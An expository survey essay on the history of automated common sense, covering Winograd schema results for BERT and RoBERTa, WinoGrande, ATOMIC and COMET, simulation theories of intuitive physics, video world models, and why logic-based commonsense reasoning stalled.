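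Facebook's RoBERTa followed in July. It had the same architecture as BERT but was trained on 160 gigabytes of text (*Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting*, 2024). *Detecting Insincere Questions from Text* (2020) puts BERT's training text at 16 gigabytes and lists Trinh and Le's Stories among RoBERTa's additional sources. In November, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 42,000 new questions and reached 90.1% on the Winograd Schema Challenge (*WinoGrande*, 2019). People score between 92% and 97% on the challenge.

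| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | nothing | 61.9% |
| BERT | 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences | 61.9% |
| BERT | about 1,300 student questions | 71.4% |
| BERT | both | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa | about 1,900 student questions | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa | about 42,000 WinoGrande questions | 90.1% |

The Wikipedia sentences alone made no difference, while the students' questions added almost ten points. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa added about eleven more, and the larger set of questions added another seven. General training on text therefore accounts for much of the rise, but so does training on questions like those in the test.

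### WinoGrande and a stricter score

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that models were getting right answers for the wrong reasons, and built WinoGrande as a harder test. They paid crowd workers to write pairs of sentences, and other workers checked that the answers were clear and could not be guessed from word associations.

An algorithm then looked for patterns that people would miss. It represented each question as a list of numbers taken from RoBERTa and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of the questions. If at least three quarters of the classifiers tested on a question got it right, the question probably contained a giveaway, and the algorithm could discard it. In one discarded pair, a monkey loved some balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting in one question and dull in the other. Matching "exciting" with the balls he loved and "dull" with the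 blocks he ignored gives the right answers without any reasoning about the situation.

About 12,000 of some 47,000 questions remained. People got 94% of the test questions right. RoBERTa got 79.1% right, but only after training on the full collection, including the discarded questions. When it trained on the remaining questions alone, it did no better than chance. In their review, Kocijan and colleagues mention a suspicion that training on the full set had led it to exploit a hidden pattern.

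Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, tested the fine-tuned RoBERTa more strictly. When they gave it a point only for getting both sentences of a pair right, its score on the original schemas fell from 90% to 79% (guessing would score 25%). They also deleted parts of the sentences so that no person could answer. Given only the last clause, such as "because it is too large", RoBERTa still chose correctly 65% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, so the supposedly Google-proof schemas contained usable clues. WinoGrande had far fewer, and RoBERTa scored 53% on the same test there.

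Elazar and colleagues then tested BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and had each model choose between "large" and "small". All the models performed at chance under the strict score. The researchers concluded that progress had come mostly from training on the task and little from pre-training.

Results from larger models weaken this conclusion, because they show that practice on tens of thousands of questions was not essential. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the 273 sentences without fine-tuning, though its training text had included some of the questions. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% on WinoGrande when given a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

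### What the designers concluded

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and two co-authors (2022) look back on the challenge and accept that, as originally formulated, it "has largely been overcome". They also accept that several of their own assumptions were wrong.

One was that schemas would be easy to write, so that researchers could make a separate test for each area of common sense. English has strict but poorly understood conventions for pronouns, which ruin many promising examples. Suppose a sentence gives two reasons why a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase, first that the trophy is an awkward shape and then that "it is too small". A writer can't expect readers to take "it" to mean the suitcase. The collection therefore stayed small and uneven. Only one schema involves what people think about other people's knowledge, which Davis had found hard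 to represent.

The test's designers had also assumed that its quality would be easy to check. A program's answers are easy to mark, but it is hard to tell whether a schema is Google-proof, because language models find much subtler patterns than the simple counts of search results the designers had in mind. WinoGrande did not solve this problem. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of its filtered questions had lost their twin and that some were plainly faulty. One mentions square tablecloths and then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

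The designers' most important mistake was to assume that any program would have to use common sense to interpret these pronouns, as people seem to do.

Several researchers had warned the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge about its weaknesses. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the test would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Ed Hovy said that year that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan, who led the 2022 paper, was a graduate student when he produced the 72.5% result. Craig Boutilier asked in 2012 whether the designers would be convinced that a program was intelligent if it passed. Ortiz and others suggested in 2013 that programs should have to explain their answers, but the designers saw no clear way to mark explanations.

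Kocijan and colleagues give several reasons why success on the test did not show commonsense reasoning. A fine-tuned model may be able to use what it knows about sizes only to interpret pronouns. The fact that a large object won't fit in a small container applies to loading a van or programming a robot as well as to reading a story, but the test covers only reading. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for that choice from a list.

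Other evidence supports the point about narrowness, at least for models of that generation. Lee's *Does AI understand common sense?* reports experiments by Ke Shen of the University of Southern California in which RoBERTa did much worse on commonsense tests it had not been trained on. When Shen replaced the correct answer to each question with a wrong one, the models still clearly favoured one of the options.

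### Moving the goalposts

People who believe that language models have common sense can reply that Davis and his colleagues decided the Winograd Schema Challenge did not measure common sense only after a program had passed it. The field had chosen the test, and in 2012 its designers claimed, in the strongest version of their view, that anything that passed was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They also called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of words could settle Winograd's own example.

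The reply is partly right, because the 2012 paper's prediction failed and the test's designers had promised not to mind if statistical methods succeeded. They did add that a program using statistics alone, without knowledge of the world, would not be "conforming to the spirit of the test". This caveat helps little, because the two sides disagree about whether a network trained on text has knowledge of the world.

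But the designers had good reasons to give up the test. Hofstadter raised his objection five years before the contest and eight years before anyone passed, so it wasn't invented to explain away a success. The experiment with deleted clauses showed that clues remained in the sentences regardless of who took the test. Davis and his colleagues also said openly that their assumptions had been wrong, which people who merely raise the standard after a success seldom do.

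A faulty test is not evidence against the models either. Kocijan and colleagues write that a system passed WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning", so they must be relying on other evidence, such as nonsensical answers from the models of the time. That evidence goes out of date as the models change. They proposed that future tests check whether programs can answer open-ended questions about long documents, or carry out new tasks from spoken or written instructions. Language models now routinely do both, so the argument is now about how reliably they do them.

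### Training networks on written facts

Some researchers tried a middle course, in which people wrote commonsense facts in plain language and a network learned to extend them. In 2019 Maarten Sap, Yejin Choi and colleagues published ATOMIC, a collection of about 877,000 short if-then statements written by crowd workers. For an everyday event, the statements describe what the person involved probably wanted, needed to do beforehand or felt afterwards, and how others might react. For example, if one person compliments another, the other will probably return the compliment.

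ATOMIC kept the idea that people should write knowledge down but dropped formal logic. Its entries are phrases with no exact definitions, and they describe what is likely, so they cannot contradict one another as axioms can.

Any fixed list has gaps, so Antoine Bosselut, Choi and colleagues built COMET in 2019 by fine-tuning a pre-trained language model on ATOMIC. Given an event that was not in the collection, COMET could generate likely causes and effects. Human judges accepted about 77% of its best guesses, and about 92% when it was trained the same way on ConceptNet.

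Ye and colleagues also used ConceptNet's links to train BERT. They found sentences that mentioned two linked concepts, hid one of the concepts, and trained BERT to choose it from a list of similar words. After further fine-tuning on the students' questions, BERT scored 75.5% on the 273 schemas, three points more than Kocijan's model. RoBERTa's extra text and WinoGrande's extra questions raised scores far more.

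Researchers eventually used language models to write the commonsense statements too. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2022), Peter West, Choi and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to produce millions of new statements in ATOMIC's style and trained another network to filter out the bad ones. Judges accepted more of the filtered statements than of those that people had written. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the statements, and it outperformed GPT-3 at producing them. Once general models could answer commonsense questions well when asked directly, there was much less reason to build a separate model for commonsense facts.

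## The view that physical common sense is simulation

Many cognitive scientists think that people predict how objects such as blocks and boxes will behave by running a rough simulation in the mind. If they are right, a machine might get physical common sense from a physics engine like those in video games, without anyone having to write axioms about these objects.

### A physics engine in the mind

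A physics engine is a program that calculates how a scene changes, one short step of time after another. Suppose a ball is at height x and moving upwards at speed v, which is negative when the ball falls. With a time step Δ and gravity g, the program repeats two rules until x reaches 0:

- First, the height x becomes x + v·Δ.
- Then the speed v becomes v − g·Δ.

In a simulation with steps of 0.1 seconds and g rounded to 10, a ball released from 1 metre lands after five steps, or 0.5 seconds. The exact answer is about 0.45 seconds, and shorter steps would give a closer result. An engine for solid objects applies similar rules to every object at once and adds friction and collisions.

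Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine" that works from a slightly inaccurate estimate of where objects are. To judge a tower of blocks, their model repeatedly shifts each block by a small random distance, adds a push as weak as a light tap, and runs an ordinary physics engine. Its answer to "Will it fall?" is the average share of blocks that fall across these runs.

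In the first experiment, 13 people rated how likely each of 60 ten-block towers was to fall. They were right only 66% of the time, but the model made much the same mistakes. Its answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.64 for a simulation that used the blocks' exact positions. One tower would have stayed up, but it was so delicately balanced that almost every shifted copy fell, and people rated it among the least stable.

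Four more experiments changed the question, the weights of the blocks or the scene. In the last one, people imagined a table being bumped and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off.

| What people judged | Correlation with full model | Correlation with a reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a tower would fall | 0.92 | 0.64 (exact positions) |
| Which way it would fall | 0.80 | 0.61 (exact positions) |
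| Whether it would fall, with heavy and light blocks | 0.80 | 0.63 (ignores weight) |
| Which way it would fall, with heavy and light blocks | 0.78 | 0.41 (ignores weight) |
| Which colour would fall off a bumped table | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles on the table) |

The best evidence for the theory is that one engine could answer several different questions, including some about scenes that people had never seen. Battaglia and colleagues fitted the amount of uncertainty about positions to the first experiment and kept it for the rest. A logical theory would need axioms about balance, weight and obstacles to do the same, and Davis's container axioms allow an object to rest in mid-air. The researchers also tried to predict people's answers without any physics, from visible features such as a tower's height, but these predictions were worse in every experiment. The theory does not require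 much computing either, since the variation in people's answers suggested that they run only about three to seven simulations per judgment.

In *Mind Games*, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017) compare this mental engine to video game engines, which trade accuracy for speed. They connect it with evidence that young infants have general expectations about how objects move.

### Where people seem to do something else

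In the experiments with blocks, participants made short-term predictions about a few solid objects, which is what physics engines do best. In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) accept that people sometimes use something like simulation, but think it is a small part of how people reason about objects.

One of their examples comes from a 2013 study by supporters of simulation. People watched a ball bounce around a table with obstacles and kept guessing whether it would reach a red or a green target first. A noisy simulation matched their guesses in most cases. But when the walls forced the ball to reach one target first, people knew the answer much sooner than the simulation predicted. Davis's container theory proves a similar conclusion, that a ball must cross a red zone before reaching a green one.

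Davis, two of his co-authors and another colleague ran their own experiments and found that people commit the conjunction fallacy about physical events, judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Simulation should not produce this error, because every run in which both events happen is also a run in which the one event happens. Someone who ran a few fresh simulations for each question might occasionally get the order wrong by chance, but the averages should still be in the right order. People also often failed to notice when one or two of about ten objects appeared or disappeared, although a simulation has to keep track of them all.

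People's physical predictions also depend on how the question is asked. People do very badly when asked to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, but they do well when asked to place a bucket to catch the weight. A single simulation engine would presumably give the same path for both tasks.

### Reasoning with signs

AI researchers had developed qualitative reasoning, a symbolic method related to simulation, long before these experiments. It also steps a system forward from state to state, but it records only whether each quantity is above or below some important value and whether it is rising or falling. Johan de Kleer used an early version in 1975 to analyse an object on a roller coaster.

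Davis illustrates the method with a block on a horizontal spring. Let p be the block's position, R its position when the spring is at rest, and v its velocity, with right as the positive direction. Two rules describe the system:

- p rises when v is positive, falls when v is negative, and is steady when v is zero.
- v rises when p < R, because the squeezed spring pushes the block to the right. It falls when p > R and is steady when p = R.

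(Davis's survey misprints the condition for falling as p < R.) Since p can be below, at or above R, and v can be negative, zero or positive, there are nine possible states. A block that is at R with zero velocity stays there. The rules link the other eight in a loop:

| State | Position | Velocity | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left of R | zero | starts moving right |
| 2 | left of R | rightward | reaches R |
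| 3 | at R | rightward | passes R |
| 4 | right of R | rightward | slows to a stop |
| 5 | right of R | zero | starts moving left |
| 6 | right of R | leftward | reaches R |
| 7 | at R | leftward | passes R |
| 8 | left of R | leftward | slows to a stop, back to state 1 |

A program can work out this diagram, which researchers call an envisionment, without knowing the block's mass or the spring's stiffness. The diagram shows that the block will swing back and forth, but not how fast or whether the swings will get smaller.

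Davis and Marcus count qualitative reasoning among four areas of real progress in automating common sense, along with reasoning about categories, time and action. Researchers have applied it to circuits, ecosystems and engineering. Davis and Marcus report in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* (2016) that several companies used one qualitative reasoning program for years to analyse failures in cars' electrical systems.

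Qualitative reasoning works well when a few numbers describe the system and only their direction of change matters, but many physical problems depend on shape. A basketball rolls smoothly in any direction, while an American football rolls smoothly only on its side, turning around its long axis. Explaining this requires reasoning about the ball's three-dimensional shape, which a short list of rising and falling quantities can't capture.

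### A closed can half full of sand

In their 2016 article, Davis and Marcus list twelve difficulties with using simulation for physical reasoning. They conclude that simulation works well when the task is prediction, the information is complete, a good theory of the materials exists, and the scales of time and space are not extreme.

In his survey the following year, Davis gave the example of a closed can, half full of sand, that someone shakes up and down a few times. Anyone can tell that the sand stays in the can. A pure simulation would need the shape and starting position of every grain and the exact path of the can, and would have to trace every collision between grains. The rule that things stay inside a closed container gives the answer in one step.

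Part of the problem is incomplete information. In another of Davis and Marcus's examples, an airline loses a locked suitcase with a shirt in it. The suitcase turns up in Dallas three days later, battered but still locked. The shirt must still be inside, even though nobody knows what happened to the suitcase on the way.

Simulation researchers reply that a program can simulate many possibilities and count the outcomes, as Battaglia and colleagues did with their shifted blocks. It can also reason backwards from an observed scene. *Inferring Mass In Complex Scenes* (2016) gives the example of a forklift about to tip over. Its load must be heavy, because with a lighter load the forklift would probably stay upright. Reasoning backwards answers the complaint that simulation is useful only for prediction, at least for hidden quantities such as weight.

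But the reply assumes that someone can assign sensible probabilities to whatever is unknown. That is easy for small errors in a block's position but hard for three days of baggage handling. Davis and Marcus also describe a nut on a bolt whose threads are hidden. A program that generates nuts and bolts at random will never find a pair that fit, so it needs information about how threads work before it starts. Sampling can also miss rare events, so a tool balanced on the edge of a scaffold may still be a danger to someone below even if it misses them in every simulation.

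Another objection is that the physics needed for a simulation may be unknown. Most people know that scissors won't cut firewood, yet good physical models of household cutting tools are hard to find. Davis and Marcus also imagine an odd green object on a beach with white stuff in a hollow at the top. Someone who has never seen either substance still knows that lifting the object won't send the white stuff twenty feet into the air.

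One reply is that a program can learn an object's properties by watching it. *Galileo* (Wu, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015) puts a physics engine inside a program that searches for the mass, friction and shape that would account for what a video shows. This works for properties the engine already includes, but not for a substance whose behaviour the engine's equations don't cover, and the white stuff may be such a substance.

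The can of sand is mainly an example of irrelevant detail. Two separate towers of blocks are another example. If someone drops a block on one tower, the engine must recalculate the forces in the other at every step, even though they still balance. Davis and Marcus point out that this is the frame problem again.

Simulation researchers answer that a mental simulation can be much cruder than an engineer's. One 2011 model of balls bouncing in a container lets each ball wander at random and ignores the collisions. Battaglia and colleagues add that people may use rules of thumb instead when a simulation would take too long. Davis and colleagues respond that someone still has to choose a simplification that suits the problem, and that this choice is not a simulation.

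Once the simulation theory allows rules of thumb, "things stay in closed containers" could be one of them. Its supporters and critics then disagree mostly about how often people simulate and how often they use rules. Davis and Marcus acknowledged in 2016 that it was difficult or impossible to say what fraction of physical reasoning a machine could do by simulation.

### Simulators that learn from video

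Programmers write the laws of motion into a physics engine, whereas a world model is a neural network that learns to predict how a scene will change, usually from large amounts of video. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns by hiding part of a video and predicting a numerical summary of the hidden part instead of its pixels. VideoMAE v2 fills in the missing pixels. Some world models also take an action as input, so that a robot can compare the likely results of different moves. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 produce whole clips from a written description.

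Researchers often test these models by adapting experiments in which infants stare longer at impossible events. They make pairs of nearly identical videos, one possible and one impossible. For example, a solid object stops at an obstacle in one video and passes through it in the other. The model predicts what comes next, and its surprise score is the distance between that prediction and its summary of what the video then shows. The model passes a pair if the impossible video gets the higher score, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

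V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, reached 98% on an early test of this kind. Newer tests are much harder. On GRASP, which has 2,048 pairs, the same family of model scored 50.7%, according to *Time-JEPA* (2026), and a version with further training on physical measurements scored 57.8%. Some of the drop may come from differences in the two groups' scoring setups.

IntPhys 2 uses realistic scenes with moving cameras to test whether models recognize that objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move along unbroken paths and do not pass through one another. Its designers controlled the videos closely to prevent models from relying on superficial cues, as *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the internal representations of several video models all scored between roughly 55%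 and 68%.

Physion allows a direct comparison with people. It shows the first second and a half or so of a simulated scene and asks whether two marked objects will touch. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, trained a classifier on top of V-JEPA 2 using about 8,000 labelled clips, and compared its answers with those of about 100 people per clip:

| Type of scene | V-JEPA 2 | People |
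|---|---|---|
| Linking | 75.6% | 63.8% |
| Containment | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| Towers | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 68.7% |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 87.7% |
| All eight types | 73.2% | 74.2% |

The totals are almost equal, but the model does worse where one event sets off another. Li and colleagues suspect that it relies on regularities in the visible scene rather than simulating what happens next. They also found that the model disagreed with the majority of people on 26.4% of clips, while two halves of the human group disagreed with each other on only 4.8%. That comparison makes people look more uniform than they are, because a majority vote hides differences between individuals.

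Models that generate video also do better on appearance than on physics. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) used automated questions to score clips from 0 to 1. Sora 2 got 0.95 for showing the right objects and 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 got 0.98 and 0.68. General-purpose models have a similar weakness. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with people's in 258 psychology experiments and found the weakest match in physical reasoning.

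### Do learned simulators escape the objections?

Learned simulators avoid the most obvious difficulty with the can of sand, which is having to specify the shape of each grain. V-JEPA 2 needs only video, and its summary of a scene can leave the grains out.

Irrelevant details still affect its predictions. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that changing the colours throughout a clip could lower a V-JEPA 2 model's surprise score, although the physics was the same. They also rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. The ball should stop at the platform and fall through the hole, but on average the model gave stopping the higher surprise score in both cases, even though passing through a solid platform is impossible. The study was small and covered only one kind of scene, but it shows that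 a surprise score can depend on the type of movement and miss whether the movement is possible.

Inferring hidden physical properties is still difficult too. Physion++ includes pairs of scenes in which the objects start in the same places but differ in a hidden property, such as friction, so that they touch in only one of the two. *PhysMind* (2026) turns each video into a runnable simulation. It got both scenes right in 27.1% of pairs, about four points better than random guessing, while GPT-5.5 did no better than guessing. Setting up a simulator has at least become easier. *3DPhysVideo* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to estimate the physical properties its simulator needs, though people sometimes adjust them by hand.

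Video models help least with incomplete information. V-JEPA 2 did better than people on Physion's containment scenes, but the task there is to predict whether two particular objects will touch in the next few seconds. The suitcase question is about three days that no camera recorded, and its answer has to be right whatever happened during that time. A language model can at least take the question in words, and researchers have separate text-only tests of physical knowledge.

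## Explanations for why the logical programme stalled

Few researchers were still writing axioms about falling objects by the time neural networks were learning about them from video. Some explanations for this decline concern the difficulty of common sense itself or problems with logic, while others concern what researchers chose to work on and which work was rewarded. Several can be true at once, but some have much better evidence than others.

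### Five obstacles

In 2015 Davis and Marcus gave five main reasons why nobody had come close to building a satisfactory commonsense reasoner:

- Researchers only partly understand many domains, such as physical processes and people's plans, and have hardly touched others, such as biology and social institutions.
- Situations that look simple, such as the horse's head scene in *The Godfather*, can have a complicated logical structure.
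- Everyday conclusions are nearly always plausible rather than certain.
- In many domains a few cases are very common, and a long tail of rare cases makes up much of the rest.
- It is often hard to tell how general a piece of knowledge should be.

These obstacles face every method of automating common sense, so they can't by themselves explain why logic lost ground to other approaches.

The neglect of whole domains is easy to confirm. In his 2017 survey, Davis described the logical work on everyday physics as small and scattered, with no shared framework, and noted that he had written a significant fraction of it himself. The programme of that year's symposium on commonsense reasoning, on the Commonsense Reasoning website, lists 21 papers. Judging by the titles, at least eight develop a general formalism, such as the situation calculus or a logic of argument, and none deals with solid objects,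 liquids, living things or institutions. But citing this neglect comes close to restating that the programme stalled, and it doesn't explain why so few people worked on these domains.

Hidden complexity helps explain why those who did work on these theories moved slowly. The container theory, for example, needed 72 axioms to support five obvious inferences. This complexity makes the work laborious, but Davis and his co-authors still proved all five.

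### The long tail

Davis and Marcus illustrate the long tail with three-word phrases. "Of the year" is very common, while "moldy blueberry soda" is clear in meaning but appeared on no page that Google found in June 2015. Such phrases are easy to find in ordinary prose. One book review they checked had at least eight, not counting those with names, that Google found nowhere else.

A program that handles only the common cases does fairly well quickly, but then improves more and more slowly because each further rare case adds so little. Davis and Marcus conjecture that common sense has a long tail too. For example, a robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but few texts mention this and few waiters will ever need to know it. They offer no measurements to support this conjecture.

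The long tail should be a bigger problem for a list of facts than for a theory. A list needs separate entries for cockroaches, soap and broken glass, while a good theory of dirt and drinking would cover all of these as well as cases nobody had thought of. Davis and Marcus expect an intelligent robot to work out the fact about the cockroach from such a theory. But for this to work, the theory's author has to state its axioms at the right level of generality.

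### The pin in the carrot

If you stick a pin into a carrot, you make a hole in the carrot and not in the pin. Davis and Marcus ask how general the rule behind this should be. Here are three candidates, leaving out times:

1. Pin(x) ∧ Carrot(y) ∧ StickInto(x, y) → HasHole(y)
2. Sharp(x) ∧ StickInto(x, y) → HasHole(y)
3. Harder(x, y) ∧ KeepsShape(y) ∧ StickInto(x, y) → HasHole(y)

Rule 1 is true, but it covers only one kind of implement and one material. A program would need more rules for nails in wood and staples in paper, and with 1,000 kinds of implement and 1,000 materials it could need a million rules.

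Rule 2 covers the nails and the staples, but it is both too broad and too narrow. A pin stuck into water leaves no hole, because the water closes up at once, and a finger can make a hole in a knitted mitten without being sharp.

Rule 3 handles the water correctly, since water doesn't keep its shape. It still doesn't cover the mitten, because a finger is not obviously harder than wool. It also depends on what KeepsShape means. Bread dough holds a thumbprint for a while and then fills it in, and a spade leaves a clean slot in clay but not in dry sand. Defining the predicate properly would require a theory of materials, and the logical literature on physics contains little to start from. None of the three rules implies that the pin stays whole, either, which requires a frame axiom.

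Davis and Marcus knew of no general solution. They added that a program that compares new cases with remembered examples instead of using rules faces the same choice in another form. It has to decide which features make two cases similar, for example that a carrot's firmness matters but its colour does not.

### Fourteen kinds of plausible inference

An author could keep rule 2 as a default and record water as an exception. Reasoning by default is only one kind of plausible inference, and Davis's survey distinguishes fourteen. The last column of this table is a rough guide to which existing theory suits each kind:

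| Kind of inference | Example | Theory that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| From frequencies | Most Parisians speak French, so Pierre in Paris probably does | probability |
| From random processes | Five cards are likelier to contain a pair than to be a flush | probability |
| From what is typical | Tweety is a bird, so Tweety presumably lives in a tree | defaults |
| From subjective likelihood | A close friend from ten years ago will almost certainly remember you | probability, but with nothing to count |
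| Combining evidence | Two friends' praise for a film counts for more than one friend's | probability |
| From vague words | A "short" chief executive is under six feet tall | disputed |
| Induction | Every mouse you have seen is small, so all mice are | none fits well |
| Scientific theorising | The elements' chemical properties repeat in order of atomic weight | none fits well |
| Explanation | There are puddles all over the street, so it rained | probability, given the odds of each cause |
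| Closed world | The blocks you know about are the only ones that matter | defaults |
| Closed relation | Two friends whom you know separately are not mother and son | defaults |
| Unique names | The newly appointed judge is not the man you see in the lift | defaults |
| Absence of news | You have never heard of a younger brother, so you have none | defaults |
| Rules of conversation | What someone tells you is relevant, true and complete enough | none fits well |

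Default logic and circumscription suit inferences that fill gaps in a description, such as the assumption that no hidden block matters. But they treat every conclusion as equally firm, so praise from two friends is no stronger evidence that a film is good than praise from one. Default logic also accepts the last conclusion in a long chain of defaults as readily as the first, even though ten defaults that are each true 90% of the time, independently of one another, are all true together only about 35% of the time.

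Probability handles both cases, but it needs numbers, and someone has to decide which numbers apply. Of the 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, 5,148 are flushes, so the chance that Joe's hand is a flush is about 0.2%. Anyone who then learns that Joe has two pairs must drop this figure, because a hand with two pairs can't be a flush. Davis points out that the step from a count to a likelihood is therefore itself non-monotonic.

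Probability also fits induction awkwardly. A child who has seen 100 small mice concludes that mice are small. Suppose you instead start by treating every possible share of small mice as equally likely, and then see 100 mice, all small. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next mouse is small is 101/102, or about 99%, but the chance that the next 1,000 mice are all small is 101/1,101, or about 9%.

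Belief revision is a theory of what to give up when a new fact contradicts your beliefs. Its best-known version is a set of principles that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Suppose you believe that all birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, and you learn that Tweety can't fly. You have to drop one of the two beliefs, and the principles allow either. But they don't help you infer rain from the puddles. If you had no earlier opinion about the street, the puddles contradict nothing, so you just add them and their logical consequences to your beliefs, and rain is not one of those consequences.

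Davis found that theorists usually take one kind of plausible inference as central and try to treat the others as variants of it. Nobody has established how the fourteen kinds relate, or exactly when each is reasonable. Never having heard of a younger brother is a good reason to think you have none. But never having heard that Mark Twain had children is a poor reason to think he had none, because you could easily have missed the fact that he did. To tell the two cases apart, a program needs information about how people learn such facts.

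Plausible inference is the deepest of the five obstacles because it affects how theories combine. In deduction, a proof from one author's axioms still holds after others add theirs, which is why Hayes could imagine a committee whose members each formalised a different part of everyday physics. With defaults, a new axiom anywhere can cancel a conclusion somewhere else, so two authors who have tested their theories separately must test them again together. Davis's container theory avoided this difficulty by using no defaults, so it could not be used to infer whether a person can pick up a cup.

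The obstacle may be surmountable. Davis noted that researchers had used non-monotonic logic extensively only for categories, time and knowledge, and had done little to connect probabilistic logic with common sense.

### Inference that takes too long

Bar-Hillel suspected in 1958 that a program with millions of facts would never find the ones it needed. Later mathematical results gave this worry some support. Davis reports that, with rare exceptions, inference is intractable even in spatial languages with very few relations and only simple kinds of statement. The difficulty ranges from NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, to undecidable, meaning no program can always give the right answer.

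Alternatives are one reason automated reasoning is difficult. Suppose one box in each of 30 pairs is inside the other, but you don't know which. A program that tries every combination must check about a billion. Axioms that use both functions and equality also make the search for proofs grow very rapidly in practice, and Davis's theories of space and action rely on functions such as Place and Result. To apply a default, a program must establish that something cannot be proved, and no program can always do that in first-order logic.

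However, these results concern the hardest problems a language can express, which may not come up in practice. SAT solvers routinely handle enormous sets of formulas, even though the problem they solve is also NP-hard. Davis calls checking hardware and software designs the most successful application of automated logical inference in computer science. Engineers can keep that work manageable by choosing what to check, but a household robot has to deal with whatever happens in the kitchen.

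Mueller's work on *The Snowman* and Sharma's on the Winograd schemas were both limited by a lack of knowledge in a usable form, which also suggests that slow inference was not what held the logicists back. But nobody had a large enough theory to find out whether inference would become the bottleneck later.

### A little common sense earns little

Davis and Marcus also gave an economic reason for the slow progress. Anyone can collect a few commonsense facts, but because of the long tail, a few facts are seldom useful. A complete commonsense reasoner would be very valuable, especially in robotics, but most of the value might appear only after someone had finished a large part of the work. Software developers prefer projects that bring returns at every stage.

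Companies' products fit this explanation. Davis and Marcus found few commercial systems in 2014 that made significant use of automated common sense. IBM's Watson did some reasoning about categories, places and dates, but this contributed little to its victory on *Jeopardy!*. In June 2015 Google Translate gave the right German word for "working" in both "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working", because the right pairs of words often appeared close together in its data. When a few words separated the subject from the verb, it used the verb for functioning with the electrician and the verb for labouring with the telephone. Despite such mistakes, the program was still well worth having for most users.

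Mueller wrote in *Prospects for in-depth story understanding by computer* that the field had done little work on deep understanding of stories in the previous decade and had concentrated on easier tasks, such as extracting facts from text. He admitted that he had built a program of that kind himself.

Some partial systems did find commercial use. Car companies used qualitative reasoning for years to analyse electrical faults, and Cyc had paying customers. A car's electrical system is a closed world that its designers understand completely, so a small theory can cover it. The argument from incentives is therefore strongest for open-ended tasks such as reading stories or helping in a house. *Beating Common Sense* (2004), an article on using collected everyday facts, describes many early attempts at open-ended tasks that aimed to improve on simple keyword matching. It reports that inference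 from such facts was still unreliable because of vagueness, exceptions and logical paradoxes.

### A few favourite puzzles

Much of the academic work on the logical programme ended in a published paper rather than a program. Davis and Marcus write that other researchers judged this work either by theorems about the formalism, such as how hard inference in it is, or by the interesting examples the formalism could handle. There was essentially no set of benchmark problems, so researchers could do well by these standards without making progress toward a commonsense reasoner.

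Qualitative spatial reasoning, the field that includes RCC-8 and its relatives, is their clearest case. It produced over a thousand papers in more than twenty years, but very little of this work bears on any commonsense problem that might ever arise. Davis describes the usual project as defining a set of relations for some property such as size or direction, computing the table for combining them, and studying the mathematics of the result. The muddy children problem and the Yale shooting problem attracted similar attention.

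The foreword to the first edition of Mueller's textbook describes an eminent logician who asked why anyone would bother to devise "all those little predicate calculus theories". He saw no point in using first-order logic to describe doors and stairs because it could already express almost anything. Davis and Leora Morgenstern tried to counter this attitude when they invited papers, due in November 2001, for a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They said they preferred theories of actual domains to results about formalisms.

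The thousand papers also show that a shortage of researchers can't be the whole explanation. Few people tried to axiomatise everyday physics as Hayes proposed, but there were clearly enough logicians to do more, and most of them worked on other problems.

### Learning from data

Several careers fit Davis's view that machine learning from large bodies of text pushed logic aside. Eugene Charniak, whose thesis contained the story of Jane's piggy bank, turned from hand-coded knowledge to statistics and discussed the change in a 1993 book. Murray Shanahan, whose version of the event calculus Mueller adopted, joined the AI company DeepMind in 2017. In a keynote abstract that year, Shanahan wrote that the aim of human-level AI had slowly faded from mainstream research but had recently returned. Its new supporters, he wrote, were using neural networks, which the logical community had once rejected.

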